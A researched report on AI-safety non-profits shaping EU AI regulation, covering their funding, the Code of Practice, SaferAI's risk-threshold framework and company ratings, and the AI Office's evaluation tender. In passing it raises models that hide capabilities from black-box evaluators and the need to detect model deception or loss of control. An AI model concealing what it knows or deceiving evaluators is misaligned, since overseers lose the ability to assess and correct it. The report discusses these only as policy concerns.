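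Machado also co-wrote the organisation's 14 May 2026 report on the institutions that would handle such warnings. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with which he is affiliated, describes a six-pillar plan for governments, international bodies and frontier AI companies to detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. In its wider work on the subject, The Future Society asks for common reporting formats, secure ways to share information, early warnings and a coordinated response.

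In December 2025, The Future Society had already called for a US federal database of AI incidents, comparable to those for aircraft and medical devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Other groups with quite different politics, such as the Center for Data Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists, had also supported such a database.

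People can support incident reporting even if they disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Getting companies and governments to report promptly is hard, since a company may fear lawsuits and a government may not want to reveal that its systems were vulnerable. Secure channels help keep reports confidential, but they don't give anyone a reason to make the first report.

### The Athens Roundtable

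The Future Society tests many of these ideas at its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The fourth edition took place in the European Parliament in Brussels, the fifth in Washington in 2023 and the seventh in London in December 2025. In Washington, American senators and members of the European and Tanzanian parliaments met staff from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, FLI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the tax filing.

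In London, the organisers added closed sessions. In one, 76 experts discussed "red lines", limits that no AI developer should cross. The Future Society had promoted such limits through a global appeal a few months earlier. Another session dealt with preparing for serious incidents. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks. The Future Society (2026) explained that its staff transcribed and anonymised the discussions, then analysed them with the software platform deliberAIde. The participants' emphasis on standard reports and secure data sharing reappeared in the cross-border proposal five months later. That gives the proposal some expert backing, though the organisation had selected the experts and written the summary.

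Foundations, law firms, companies, international organisations and other non-profits sponsor the event. The Future Society said in its 2024 register entry that each sponsorship was about 1% of its budget and that together they made up 10–12.5% of its yearly income. Based on the 2023 figures, that would mean ten to twelve sponsors paying around €20,000 each.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the donor list. The five named donors supplied 96.5% of the 2023 budget, which leaves only about €70,000 for everyone else, but the sponsorships should have brought in at least €199,000. Some of the five may have sponsored the conference as part of their grants, or the percentages may describe a more typical year. The sponsors' names would help settle this and show whether any AI developers pay for a conference that their own staff attend. Each sponsor gave about 1% of the budget, far below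 the level at which the register requires a name, and the entry doesn't list them.

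## SaferAI's EU policy work from Paris

SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on EU rules from Paris. It argues that companies should manage the risks of frontier AI much as airlines and nuclear operators manage theirs. Its managing director, Henry Papadatos, co-wrote The Future Society's memo on the "state of the art", and most of SaferAI's work is similarly technical. It develops methods for managing risk, scores companies' safety policies and helps to write European standards. The final Code of Practice closely resembles SaferAI's framework in several places. This may reflect SaferAI's influence, but the Code's drafters could also have taken the same elements from older industries.

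### A small team outside Brussels

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. He had previously co-founded EffiSciences, which has trained hundreds of French students in AI safety, according to Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*. In July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* called him SaferAI's chief executive, but his undated OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, lists him only as founder and board member. If the profile is more recent, he has given up daily management, which would leave Papadatos in charge.

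Chloé Touzet, previously a researcher on employment and social affairs at the OECD, leads SaferAI's policy work. According to her OECD profile, *Chloé Touzet*, her job is to win over policymakers in France, elsewhere in Europe and internationally, so the EU institutions are only part of her work.

Manifund's page on SaferAI lists three more people in senior roles. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, managed risk work at the consultancy Gartner. James Gealy, who leads on standards, was an engineer in the aviation industry. Gábor Szórád, an entrepreneur, leads product development. The team is probably larger than these six, since the page describes many members as junior. Cornelia Kutterer, formerly Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs, advises SaferAI.

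None of these descriptions mentions a Brussels office. Lacking one may hinder SaferAI less than it would hinder a group that depends on meetings, because much of SaferAI's work goes through written drafts and technical committees.

### Donors without names

SaferAI has declined to publish a full list of its funders. According to Manifund, it has several institutional and private donors from the wider AI safety field and may name more of them privately.

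Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who gives out grants through Manifund, wrote that he was giving SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000. This is probably the $100,000 of general support listed for February 2025 in Longterm Wiki, an online database of AI-safety organisations and their grants. Gleave thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on risk management, but he worried that its inexperienced leaders were trying to do standards, ratings and policy advice all at once. The team planned to look for a narrower focus over the following six months.

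SaferAI wanted the next $300,000 for machine-learning researchers, a pool of research assistants and more hours from part-time senior staff. It also wanted to start paying Campos, who had been living on other grants. Its leaders thought they could use more than €2 million in total.

An entry in the EU's Transparency Register would list only SaferAI's largest donors. Donor secrecy matters more at SaferAI than at most small non-profits because SaferAI grades AI companies. Without a full list, outsiders can't check whether any donor has a stake in a company SaferAI grades or in one of that company's competitors.

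### Risk as a budget

The chemical, aviation and nuclear power industries face very different hazards but have developed much the same steps for managing them. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk to AI researchers, argued from this that AI companies don't need to invent risk management from scratch. SaferAI had already proposed an approach for them in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which combines the older industries' methods with the tests that AI companies already run.

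SaferAI's model is aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No regulator had set such a figure for AI companies, and the companies had not set one themselves. They accepted some level of risk whenever they decided that their safeguards were good enough, but nobody outside the companies could tell what that level was.

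Under the framework, a company first identifies risks, starting with those in the research literature. It may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Testers, including some from outside the company, then look for dangers that nobody predicted. For the most serious risks, the company does risk modelling, which means writing a step-by-step scenario of how its model could lead to harm.

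The company then sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally this is expressed as probability multiplied by severity, per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the company can describe a scenario and give it a probability instead. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is meant only as an illustration, but it is strikingly high, since at 10% a year such damage would be more likely than not within seven years.

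Engineers can't use a tolerance until they can measure something against it, so the company translates it into pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for a "key risk indicator", such as the model's score on a hacking test. The other is for a "key control indicator", such as the number of times per month users get around the model's safeguards. If the model exceeds the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold. If they can't, development stops until they do.

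The company keeps measuring during training and after release, since new tools can make a finished model more capable. But it should do most of the preparation before the final training run. Good security takes a long time to build, and the pressure to cut corners grows as the release date approaches.

Campos and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a fictional case. Once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must have "security level 3" to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Campos says this level of security would stop everyone, including dishonest employees but not governments, from stealing the model.

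The paper doesn't show the arithmetic behind the case, but some invented numbers can fill it in. Suppose the scenario is that criminals steal the model, use it to break into a large company and cause at least $500 million in damage. Experts estimate that thieves with this model would have a 40% chance of breaking in, and that a break-in would have a 25% chance of causing that much damage. The tolerance then determines how good the security must be:

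chance of theft × 0.40 × 0.25 ≤ 0.01, so chance of theft ≤ 0.10

The company may go ahead if its security keeps the yearly chance of theft at 10% or less. If a stronger model raises the chance of a successful break-in to 80%, the risk with the same security is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2% a year, which is twice the tolerance. The company must then halve the chance of theft or hold the model back.

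The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate because there are few past cases to learn from. The paper suggests structured surveys of experts, which could ask, for instance, which hacking task a model must master to raise a crime group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Experts can be badly wrong about these estimates. If a break-in really had a 75% chance of causing the damage, rather than 25%, the risk in the first case would be 3%, and the company would still have met all its thresholds. The paper acknowledges that linking test scores to real-world risk remains difficult.

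Critics can at least dispute a poor estimate. Campos complained that companies refer vaguely to biological or cyber threats and almost never describe a specific scenario, so outsiders can't judge whether a threshold is in the right place.

The framework is hardest to apply to the most dangerous models. According to the framework, tests can no longer show that a model is harmless beyond a certain level of ability, and the company needs positive evidence that it is safe, for example from a method that reliably detects deception. No method known to the framework's writers in early 2025 gave strong assurance of this kind for large language models, so the framework asks companies for credible plans to develop one. But a plan doesn't meet a control threshold, and the framework requires a company that misses the threshold to stop. Read strictly, this would halt work on such models until somebody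 finds a method, a much bigger demand than the calm vocabulary of risk management suggests.

### Marks for AI companies

SaferAI first scored AI companies' risk management in October 2024 and did so again in July 2025. According to his OECD profile, Henry Papadatos led the project with support from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The raters read each company's published safety framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. In 2025 they used 65 criteria, such as whether the company lets third parties test its models and whether it says how often it tests them.

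Anthropic came first in 2025 with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in 2024. Meta had risen sharply, since Google DeepMind's first-round score was twice Meta's, as Semafor noted.

A company that copied the industry's best practice in every area would have scored 53%, according to SaferAI's ratings page, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* Anthropic scored 35% and could have gained the other 18 points by adopting practices already in use elsewhere, since no company is best at everything. Campos described the companies as "cherry picking" practices, with one covering persuasion and another covering cyberattacks. The remaining 47 points were for things that no company did well enough. A company could fairly call that scale unrealistic, while SaferAI would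 answer that other dangerous industries do these things routinely.

Google DeepMind objected that the assessment didn't account for all its safety efforts. Campos agreed that Google did some good safety research, but said its policies contained few firm commitments. Both are probably right, because a rating based on written policies leaves out good work that a company doesn't write down.

The scale makes this harder to interpret. According to Semafor, 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means the company has implemented it in an exemplary way. The scale thus goes from measuring what a company writes at the bottom to measuring what it does at the top, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

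Written promises are still worth tracking, partly because companies change them. In his talk, Campos said Anthropic had narrowed one of its security standards ten days before releasing its Opus 4 model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by insiders. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk. Campos suspected protection against insiders had also proved harder than expected. He preferred an open change to a broken promise, but wished the company had admitted the difficulty.

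### A seat where the standards get written

SaferAI's clearest formal role in EU rules is on JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Gealy co-leads the committee's project for a standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits a specification at the international bodies ISO and IEC on how to benchmark and red-team advanced language models. Campos has worked as a technical expert at both the European and international levels.

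A project leader organises the drafting and handles other experts' comments. This gives SaferAI more influence than it would have as one commenter among hundreds, but it can't dictate the result. Other members, some of whom work for AI companies, can object, and the national standards bodies vote on the final text. According to Manifund's page, AI companies lobby hard against safety standards proposed by civil society, and much of SaferAI's work could fail for this reason even if the team does it well.

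The European standard also differs in focus from most of SaferAI's work, because the Commission ordered it to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, rather than those for frontier models. The Omnibus delay to the high-risk rules gives the committee more time. Gealy's international specification is closer to SaferAI's main concern.

The work may help SaferAI later, because people who already know the committee will have an advantage when it drafts the standards that are to replace the Code of Practice. The Future Society would have the same advantage through Nicolas Moës.

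### What the Code has in common with the framework

SaferAI also took part in drafting the Code. Papadatos writes in his own profile, *Henry Papadatos*, that he was a member of one of the Code's "expert working groups", on risk taxonomy and assessment. Membership was less exclusive than this suggests, because the groups had hundreds of members between them. In a July 2025 article for AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, he described his role more modestly, as giving feedback in the public process.

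Campos also co-authored *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* with Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025). For each safety measure in the Code's third draft, the paper lists relevant passages from companies' own documents. The list helps anyone defending the Code, because a company can hardly call a measure impossible if a competitor already promises it.

The table compares the February 2025 framework with the final Safety and Security chapter, as Campos and Papadatos describe it.

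| In SaferAI's framework | In the final Code? |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step scenarios of harm | Yes |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Yes, but companies may use words instead of numbers |
| Thresholds that the company fixes in advance | Yes, as measurable tiers of model capability |
| Regulators set the tolerable level of risk | No; each company sets its own |
| A halt if safeguards are inadequate | Yes, at least for release |
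| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Yes |
| A named manager for each risk, and internal audit | Yes |
| Safe ways for staff to report problems | Weakly, within a general commitment on safety culture |
| Monitoring from training until after release | Yes, but not for models that a company only uses internally |

The two texts match on nearly every step of the process but differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the most important part of the aviation model. A company that signs the Code has to set its limits beforehand and stay within them, but it can choose generous limits. Papadatos accepted this for the time being, because regulators would find it hard to set good limits for every risk while the field was so young.

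The framework could have had some influence on the Code, as it came out five months after drafting began and five months before the final text. But risk owners, internal audits and fixed tolerances are standard in finance, aviation and nuclear power, and Campos counted nine experts in AI risk management among the people who ran the drafting, so they probably didn't need SaferAI to suggest these practices. Campos made only a small claim for the framework, saying that the Code had "largely improved upon" it. Comparing SaferAI's comments on each draft with the changes that followed would give better evidence of its influence.

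SaferAI clearly lost on whistleblowing. Campos said that whistleblower protection was in the first three drafts of the Code but not the fourth. He called this one of the Code's biggest failures and guessed that a large company had pushed for its removal. EU whistleblower law still covers breaches of the AI Act, so the loss is smaller than it first appears.

Papadatos was more worried about models that companies never release. The AI Act covers only models on the EU market, so a company could use a powerful model for its own AI research without applying the Code to it. He thought this gap was crucial because a loss of control could begin inside the company. He also doubted that fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

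In August 2025, Campos guessed that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. He also thought the Code would stop companies from replacing a promised halt with improvised safeguards. These predictions are now partly testable. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. All but Meta had signed the Code.

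This is a bad sign for Campos's second expectation, but it doesn't settle the question. FLI campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not a neutral judge. The index also came out a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

### Adviser, examiner and advocate

SaferAI advises governments and companies, rates companies, helps write standards and argues for stricter rules. Campos listed most of these activities in one paragraph of his 2025 talk, without discussing whether they conflict.

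The clearest problem involves G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi whose safety framework SaferAI co-wrote. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists that framework among twelve that AI developers have published. If SaferAI scored it, SaferAI would be grading its own work. It could leave out companies it has advised, or at least state the connection next to the score.

The conflict could affect other ratings too. Campos said that outside evaluators have little bargaining power, because an AI company can stop working with one that is too critical. He was talking about organisations that test models, but an organisation that hopes to advise a company has a similar reason to be lenient with it. The low scores of 2025 don't suggest that SaferAI has been lenient so far.

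SaferAI's role in developing standards creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Campos thought the AI Office could use the Code's "state of the art" wording to require a good new method within eight to twelve months of hearing about it. He named risk modelling and risk estimation as areas where research could quickly improve what companies do, and said SaferAI was working on both. SaferAI could therefore invent a method, recommend it to the AI Office, advise companies on how to use it and then mark them down for using it badly.

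One can reasonably defend this. Few people understand both frontier AI and risk management, as Campos pointed out, and a rule that kept anyone with an interest off the committees would leave them nearly empty. Company employees have at least as much at stake in the standards they help to write. SaferAI has also been open about some of its roles. Papadatos ended his favourable article on the Code by disclosing that he had contributed feedback to it.

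SaferAI's own framework sets a stricter standard than this defence does. It separates the managers who make decisions about risk from the experts who advise them, and both from the auditors who check the results, because people who depend on each other stop asking hard questions. The national bodies that vote in JTC 21 and the officials of the AI Office make the final decisions on standards and regulation, but there is no equivalent check on the ratings, for which SaferAI chooses the criteria and awards the marks itself.

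## Smaller teams: Pour Demain, GovAI, CeSIA and Talos

Since early 2026 SaferAI has also been a contractor, helping the AI Office judge the risks of frontier models. CeSIA, another Paris non-profit, has a contract from the same €9 million tender, and GovAI, a British research centre, is a subcontractor. CeSIA and GovAI have only a few people working on EU policy, so this work may give them more influence than anything they have written about the AI Act. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank with a Brussels branch, still relies on advocacy. Talos trains newcomers to AI policy and pays for some of them to work at the other groups.

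### Pour Demain Europe

In early 2026 Pour Demain had an AI team of four or five people across Brussels and Switzerland, plus consultants, according to its job advertisement for an *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*. The team also worked on an AI summit that Switzerland expected to host in 2027, so only part of its time went to EU work. In August Pour Demain advertised again, this time for a *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, who could either deal with the EU institutions from Brussels or do research and travel there often.

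Neither advertisement gives the year the Brussels branch opened. Pour Demain says it coordinated other groups while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, so it was probably active in Brussels by the winter of 2024–25. Its EU AI policy lead, Jimmy Farrell, had worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee, according to his OECD profile.

The advertisements don't name any funders either. Applicants for both posts had to answer a few short questions. In August, one of these was which two organisations, other than Pour Demain, they would support with $1 million for AI governance. The question makes sense in a field funded largely by philanthropy, though it is an unusual one for a lobbying job.

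Pour Demain claims to have shaped the Code's provisions on serious-incident reporting, outside evaluators' access to models, and enforcement. The final Code requires independent evaluation, but FLI and SaferAI wanted that too. If Pour Demain coordinated these groups as it says, the AI Office may have received several similar submissions that the groups had partly worked out together. Such coordination is normal in a campaign, but it makes it harder to credit any single group with the result.

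Its most distinctive subject is "glass-box" evaluation, in which an outside evaluator can also examine a model's internal workings or test a version without its safeguards. In black-box testing, the evaluator can only type questions and read the answers. If the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. Companies have a reason to resist giving deeper access, since each additional person who has it increases the risk that the model will leak.

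Pour Demain also wrote a report on the AI Office's need for money and staff, and organised or joined a statement on this with companies, experts and other non-profits. It says this work contributed to a similar call from the Parliament and to a hiring round for more than 40 posts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office had over 140 staff in 2026, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Commission gave those figures to an MEP who had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Pour Demain's claim to have contributed is believable, but the Commission might well have recruited anyway, since pressure from MEPs and the start of enforcement in August gave it strong reasons of its own.

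A declared meeting can mean little. On 1 September 2025 the MEP Axel Voss declared one with Pour Demain Europe, SaferAI and more than a hundred other organisations, including Google and the Premier League (*Axel Voss*, an unofficial copy of his declarations). The subject was copyright and generative AI, which is not a priority for Pour Demain or SaferAI. A simple count would still credit each of them with one meeting with a leading MEP.

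### Why GovAI is on the lobbying register

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) joined the Transparency Register on 1 May 2024 (number 644024391866-32), five months before work on the Code began. In its January 2026 entry, it declared three people, equal to 1.1 full-time staff, who worked mainly on the Code. At the €100,000 per full-time post assumed for the other groups, GovAI's lobbying would cost about €110,000 a year.

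The register also covers research meant to influence EU policy, and GovAI declared its work on the Code as research of this kind. A research centre that wants to discuss the Code with the Commission officials responsible for it usually has to register, however academic its work is. The entry shows that GovAI wants to influence the rules, but gives little information about how actively it tries to do so or in which direction.

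### CeSIA and the word-for-word claim

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) dates from 2024. Its co-founder and executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, previously led the AI safety unit of EffiSciences, which SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos had co-founded. According to Segerie's CV, CeSIA has seven people and divides its work among France, the implementation of the AI Act, and international agreements. If its staff were divided evenly, two or three would work on the EU.

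CeSIA's best-known project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal that it started and that The Future Society also promoted. CeSIA collected more than 200 signatories, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. It also publishes a textbook on AI safety and has developed tests of the safeguards meant to detect misuse of language models.

Segerie doesn't name CeSIA's donors in the CV, but he mentions Commission funding for ML4Good, a separate training programme he founded. Its graduates now include staff at the AI Office and the French AI company Mistral.

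Segerie writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of the Code's drafting and that the final draft included its recommendations "verbatim". None of the other groups makes such a strong claim about the Code. FLI and Pour Demain say they helped to shape rules, which is nearly impossible to disprove, but CeSIA's claim could be checked by comparing its recommendations with the final draft.

But the CV doesn't quote the recommendations or identify the passages, so it isn't enough to confirm the claim. That would take CeSIA's dated submissions and the successive drafts, and they would have to show that wording CeSIA proposed was missing from one draft and present in the next. Many people could independently propose a short phrase such as "independent external evaluation", but a whole matching sentence with an unusual condition in it would be hard to explain as coincidence.

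Even a long match could be misleading, as shown by the wording that FLI's paper and the French text of 2022 shared. CeSIA and the drafters could likewise have borrowed from the same third party. The claim is plausible because the drafters did ask for suggested wording, but for now Segerie's statement is the only direct evidence for it.

The same document calls him an "official evaluator" for the Code of Practice, which slightly overstates his position. CeSIA belongs to a consortium that helps the AI Office assess one type of risk, and the AI Office decides whether a company has broken the rules.

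### What the AI Office is buying

The AI Office opened the tender in July 2025 and gave bidders until 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* had announced the tender in advance and put its total value at €9.08 million.

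The European Commission needs its own tests of models to enforce the AI Act, but it lacked the staff to build them all. It therefore sought outside help through a tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which has six lots. Five cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software and methods for testing AI agents.

| Lot | Budget | Announced contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
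| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Not covered by the announcements below |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not covered by the announcements below |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | CeSIA, Apart Research, Transluce, Equistamp; FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €2.28 million together with lot 6 | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
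| 6. Testing of AI agents | See lot 5 | Not covered by the announcements below |

*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post that urged AI safety groups to bid, gives the budgets for the first four lots. The figure for the last two is the remainder of the total. The contractors' names come from Segerie's CV and the winners' announcements, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) for Lot 1 and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) for Lot 5. Of the groups covered here, at least SaferAI, GovAI and CeSIA have a share. Others may be involved in the remaining lots, and these groups have the most to offer on loss of control.

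FAR.AI, founded in 2022, is a non-profit that researches AI safety. SecureBio works on biological threats and had already won a US government contract for similar tests. Their lot is an example of the work the AI Office pays for.

The contractors first hold workshops with AI Office staff to write scenarios of harm and set a threshold for each, much as SaferAI asks companies to do in its framework. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, they fit existing tests, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, into the scenarios and build new ones that only the Commission will hold. The Commission keeps the new tests secret because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, and the score then no longer measures what the model can do.

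SecureBio (2026) will also have human experts take some of the tests, so that the models' scores can be compared with theirs. On request, contractors carry out more expensive work such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from a model. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risks and regularly brief the Commission on new models and incidents.

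Each partner's share is modest. Lot 1 is worth about €600,000 a year for six organisations and Lot 4 about €400,000 for at least five, so an equal split would give each partner €80,000 to €100,000, enough for roughly one post. The real shares are surely unequal, and the winning bids may have been below the budget. One extra post is still significant for a seven-person organisation like CeSIA.

### Advocates in the regulator's pay

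*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* said that, besides providing money, such contracts would help AI safety organisations "gain the network and influence to shape AI in Europe". Critics could quote that line against every AI-risk group that won a contract. However, nothing suggests that the winners share the writer's motives, and any consultancy hopes that one contract will lead to others.

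Contractors who help set a threshold have real influence, because they help decide which models count as dangerous. In Lot 4, for example, many current models may fail if the threshold is persuading people slightly better than a human can, but perhaps none will if it is changing a large share of voters' minds. Scientific evidence can inform the choice but can't fully settle it, and a group that thinks governments are too relaxed about AI will tend to prefer the lower threshold. AI Office staff take part in the workshops, which is a safeguard as long as they have the time and knowledge to disagree.

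Contractors also learn things that other lobbyists don't, such as which scenarios worry the AI Office and where its tests are weak. Even if they keep every document confidential, they can use this knowledge to write better-aimed comments on the next version of the Code than a digital-rights group or a small company could.

Contractors could also come to depend on the AI Office and go easy on it because it pays them. CeSIA did sign the 2026 open letter calling for full enforcement, but that is weak evidence of independence because stricter enforcement creates more demand for evaluations. Public criticism of how the AI Office runs its tests would be better evidence.

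The conflict could also damage enforcement. If the Commission fined a company partly because of a Lot 4 test and the company went to court, its lawyers would certainly mention that one of the organisations behind the test had publicly called for fines. The Commission could answer that its own officials checked the results and made the decision, but it would need records to prove it.

The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs the Commission's spending, allows the Commission to reject a bidder whose other interests could harm its work on the contract. The Commission's standard service contracts require the winners to report conflicts of interest as they arise and to hold subcontractors to the same duty. The AI Act requires experts who evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf to be independent of AI providers and able to work objectively. It is less clear whether this requirement covers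 contractors who only build the tests.

These rules suit a consultancy with a client in the industry much better than a non-profit with strong opinions. A tie to a provider is an obvious conflict, and SaferAI had one when it worked on G42's safety framework. That would matter if the AI Office ever had to assess a G42 model. CeSIA and FAR.AI also ran a workshop in London in March 2026 where staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared their risk thresholds. Such contacts are useful, but people who set thresholds for the regulator have to be careful about what they tell the companies. By contrast, neither the procurement rules nor the Act expressly treats a public position on how strict the law should be as a conflict.

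Groups don't have to declare procurement income in the Transparency Register, so a reader of GovAI's entry could miss its role in Lot 1. The simplest remedy would be for contractors to mention the contract whenever they publish an opinion on enforcement.

There is still a good case for hiring them. Few people can design a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and many of those who can work for AI developers or for non-profits that worry about AI. The main alternative, a general consultancy, has entanglements too. Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the Code before winning the lot on sociotechnical risks, so it now helps check compliance with those rules.

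Contracts like these will probably become more common. SaferAI had already agreed in October 2025 to review the risk-assessment methods of Britain's AI Security Institute for about £64,000, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. The European Commission plans a further call to set up an EU capacity to evaluate models, including their cybersecurity risks, and expects it to be running in 2027.

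### Talos

Talos takes about 50 people a year into its fellowship. They spend eight weeks in a reading group with guest speakers, then a week at a summit in Brussels, where they meet officials, think-tank heads and policy staff from AI companies. Talos then finds paid six-month placements for the strongest fellows. In 2026 it planned to add a programme for people with at least ten years of work experience, who could move straight into senior posts.

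In a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Talos Network listed the hosts of these placements. They include AI-risk groups, such as the Centre for Future Generations, FLI, The Future Society, Pour Demain and SaferAI, and organisations with other priorities, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Open Markets Institute and the OECD's AI policy team.

A junior placement costs €20,000, and Talos raises the money. A free extra colleague for half a year is substantial help for a team the size of Pour Demain's. If a fellow lobbies, the host should include them in its Transparency Register entry, but readers could not easily tell that somebody else pays for the fellow.

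Talos Network projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026, more than The Future Society spent in 2024. It expected about €2 million from previous donors. Most of its money so far has come from Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. That money came through Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Talos treated this dependence as its main practical problem. Some European government institutions hesitate to accept a fellow whose salary comes entirely from a single American donor, and internal rules can forbid it. Talos therefore wanted €200,000 from other sources, enough for ten junior placements, and reserved the money for government institutions. It admitted that it didn't yet know whether a placement in government achieves more than one in a think tank.

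Talos counts 58 of the 83 people who completed its fellowship between 2022 and 2025, or 70%, as having gone on to work directly on advanced AI policy and safety. Their employers include the AI Office, its British counterpart and the think tanks RAND Europe and CEPS. The appeal doesn't give the number working at the groups covered here. Several hosts have taken fellows in every round since 2022 and, according to Talos, see the fellowship as their best source of permanent staff, which suggests that the number isn't trivial. The wider dispute about these groups' influence includes how much it matters that some officials and lobbyists come from the same movement.

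The 70% is a weaker measure of what Talos achieves than it sounds, because people who apply for an AI policy fellowship already want to work in AI policy, and the selection favours those who would have had the best chance of a job without it. Talos also cites a survey by 80,000 Hours in which AI safety organisations ranked it second in the world as a source of policy staff. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, so the survey mainly shows that Talos is well regarded within its own community. One reader of the appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce AI risk than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs, which Talos hadn't listed among its uncertainties.

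### Campaign groups

Brussels has also begun to attract campaigners with much simpler demands. PauseAI, which held its PauseCon event in the city, wants governments to agree to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that they are safe. Law for AI Safety, a largely volunteer group that was still registering in Brussels in 2026, calls for a global treaty and has drafted freedom-of-information requests to find out what national governments know about catastrophic risks. FLI's team reviewed the draft, so the campaigners and the lobbyists are in contact, but their demands require different levels of political agreement. When Pour Demain asks for deeper access for evaluators, it accepts that companies will go on building frontier models, and the AI Office could grant much of the request by itself. Only heads of government could grant PauseAI's demand, and they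 would need Washington and Beijing to agree. CeSIA does both kinds of work, helping the AI Office test models and leading the campaign for red lines.

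## The organisations compared: size, funders and influence

The figures below have different dates and often different definitions, so the table gives only a rough idea of relative size. A dash marks a missing figure, which the organisation may have published elsewhere.

| Organisation | EU work since | Presence | Total staff | Declared EU staff (FTE) | Latest budget figure | Largest known funder | Main output |
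|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2021 | Brussels branch of a US non-profit | — | 3.25 (May 2025) | €38.5m in gifts worldwide (2025); EU share unpublished | Lightcone Foundation (2025) | AI Act proposals, website, newsletter |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2023 | Brussels headquarters | 35 FTE (2025) | — | €7.28m spent (2025) | Dreamery Foundation (early pledge of €2m a year) | Design for a CERN for AI |
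| Arq | 2026 | Brussels think tank | At least 4 people (2026) | — | — | — | Europe 2031 |
| The Future Society | 2018 (registration) | European team of a US non-profit | — | 2 (September 2024) | $1.93m spent (2024) | DALHAP Investments (2023) | Three-tier blueprint, "state of the art" memo |
| SaferAI | 2023 (founding) | Paris | At least 6 people (undated) | — | — | Full list unpublished | Risk framework, ratings, standards |
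| Pour Demain | By winter 2024–25 | Brussels branch of a Swiss think tank | 4–5 on AI (early 2026) | — | — | — | Proposals on testing and enforcement |
| GovAI | 2024 (registration) | British research centre | — | 1.1 (January 2026) | — | — | Research on the Code of Practice |
| CeSIA | 2024 (founding) | Paris | 7 people (2026) | — | — | — | Red-lines appeal, model testing |
| Talos | 2022 (first fellows) | Fellowship with a Brussels summit | — | — | €2.5m planned (2026) | Coefficient Giving | Trained staff |

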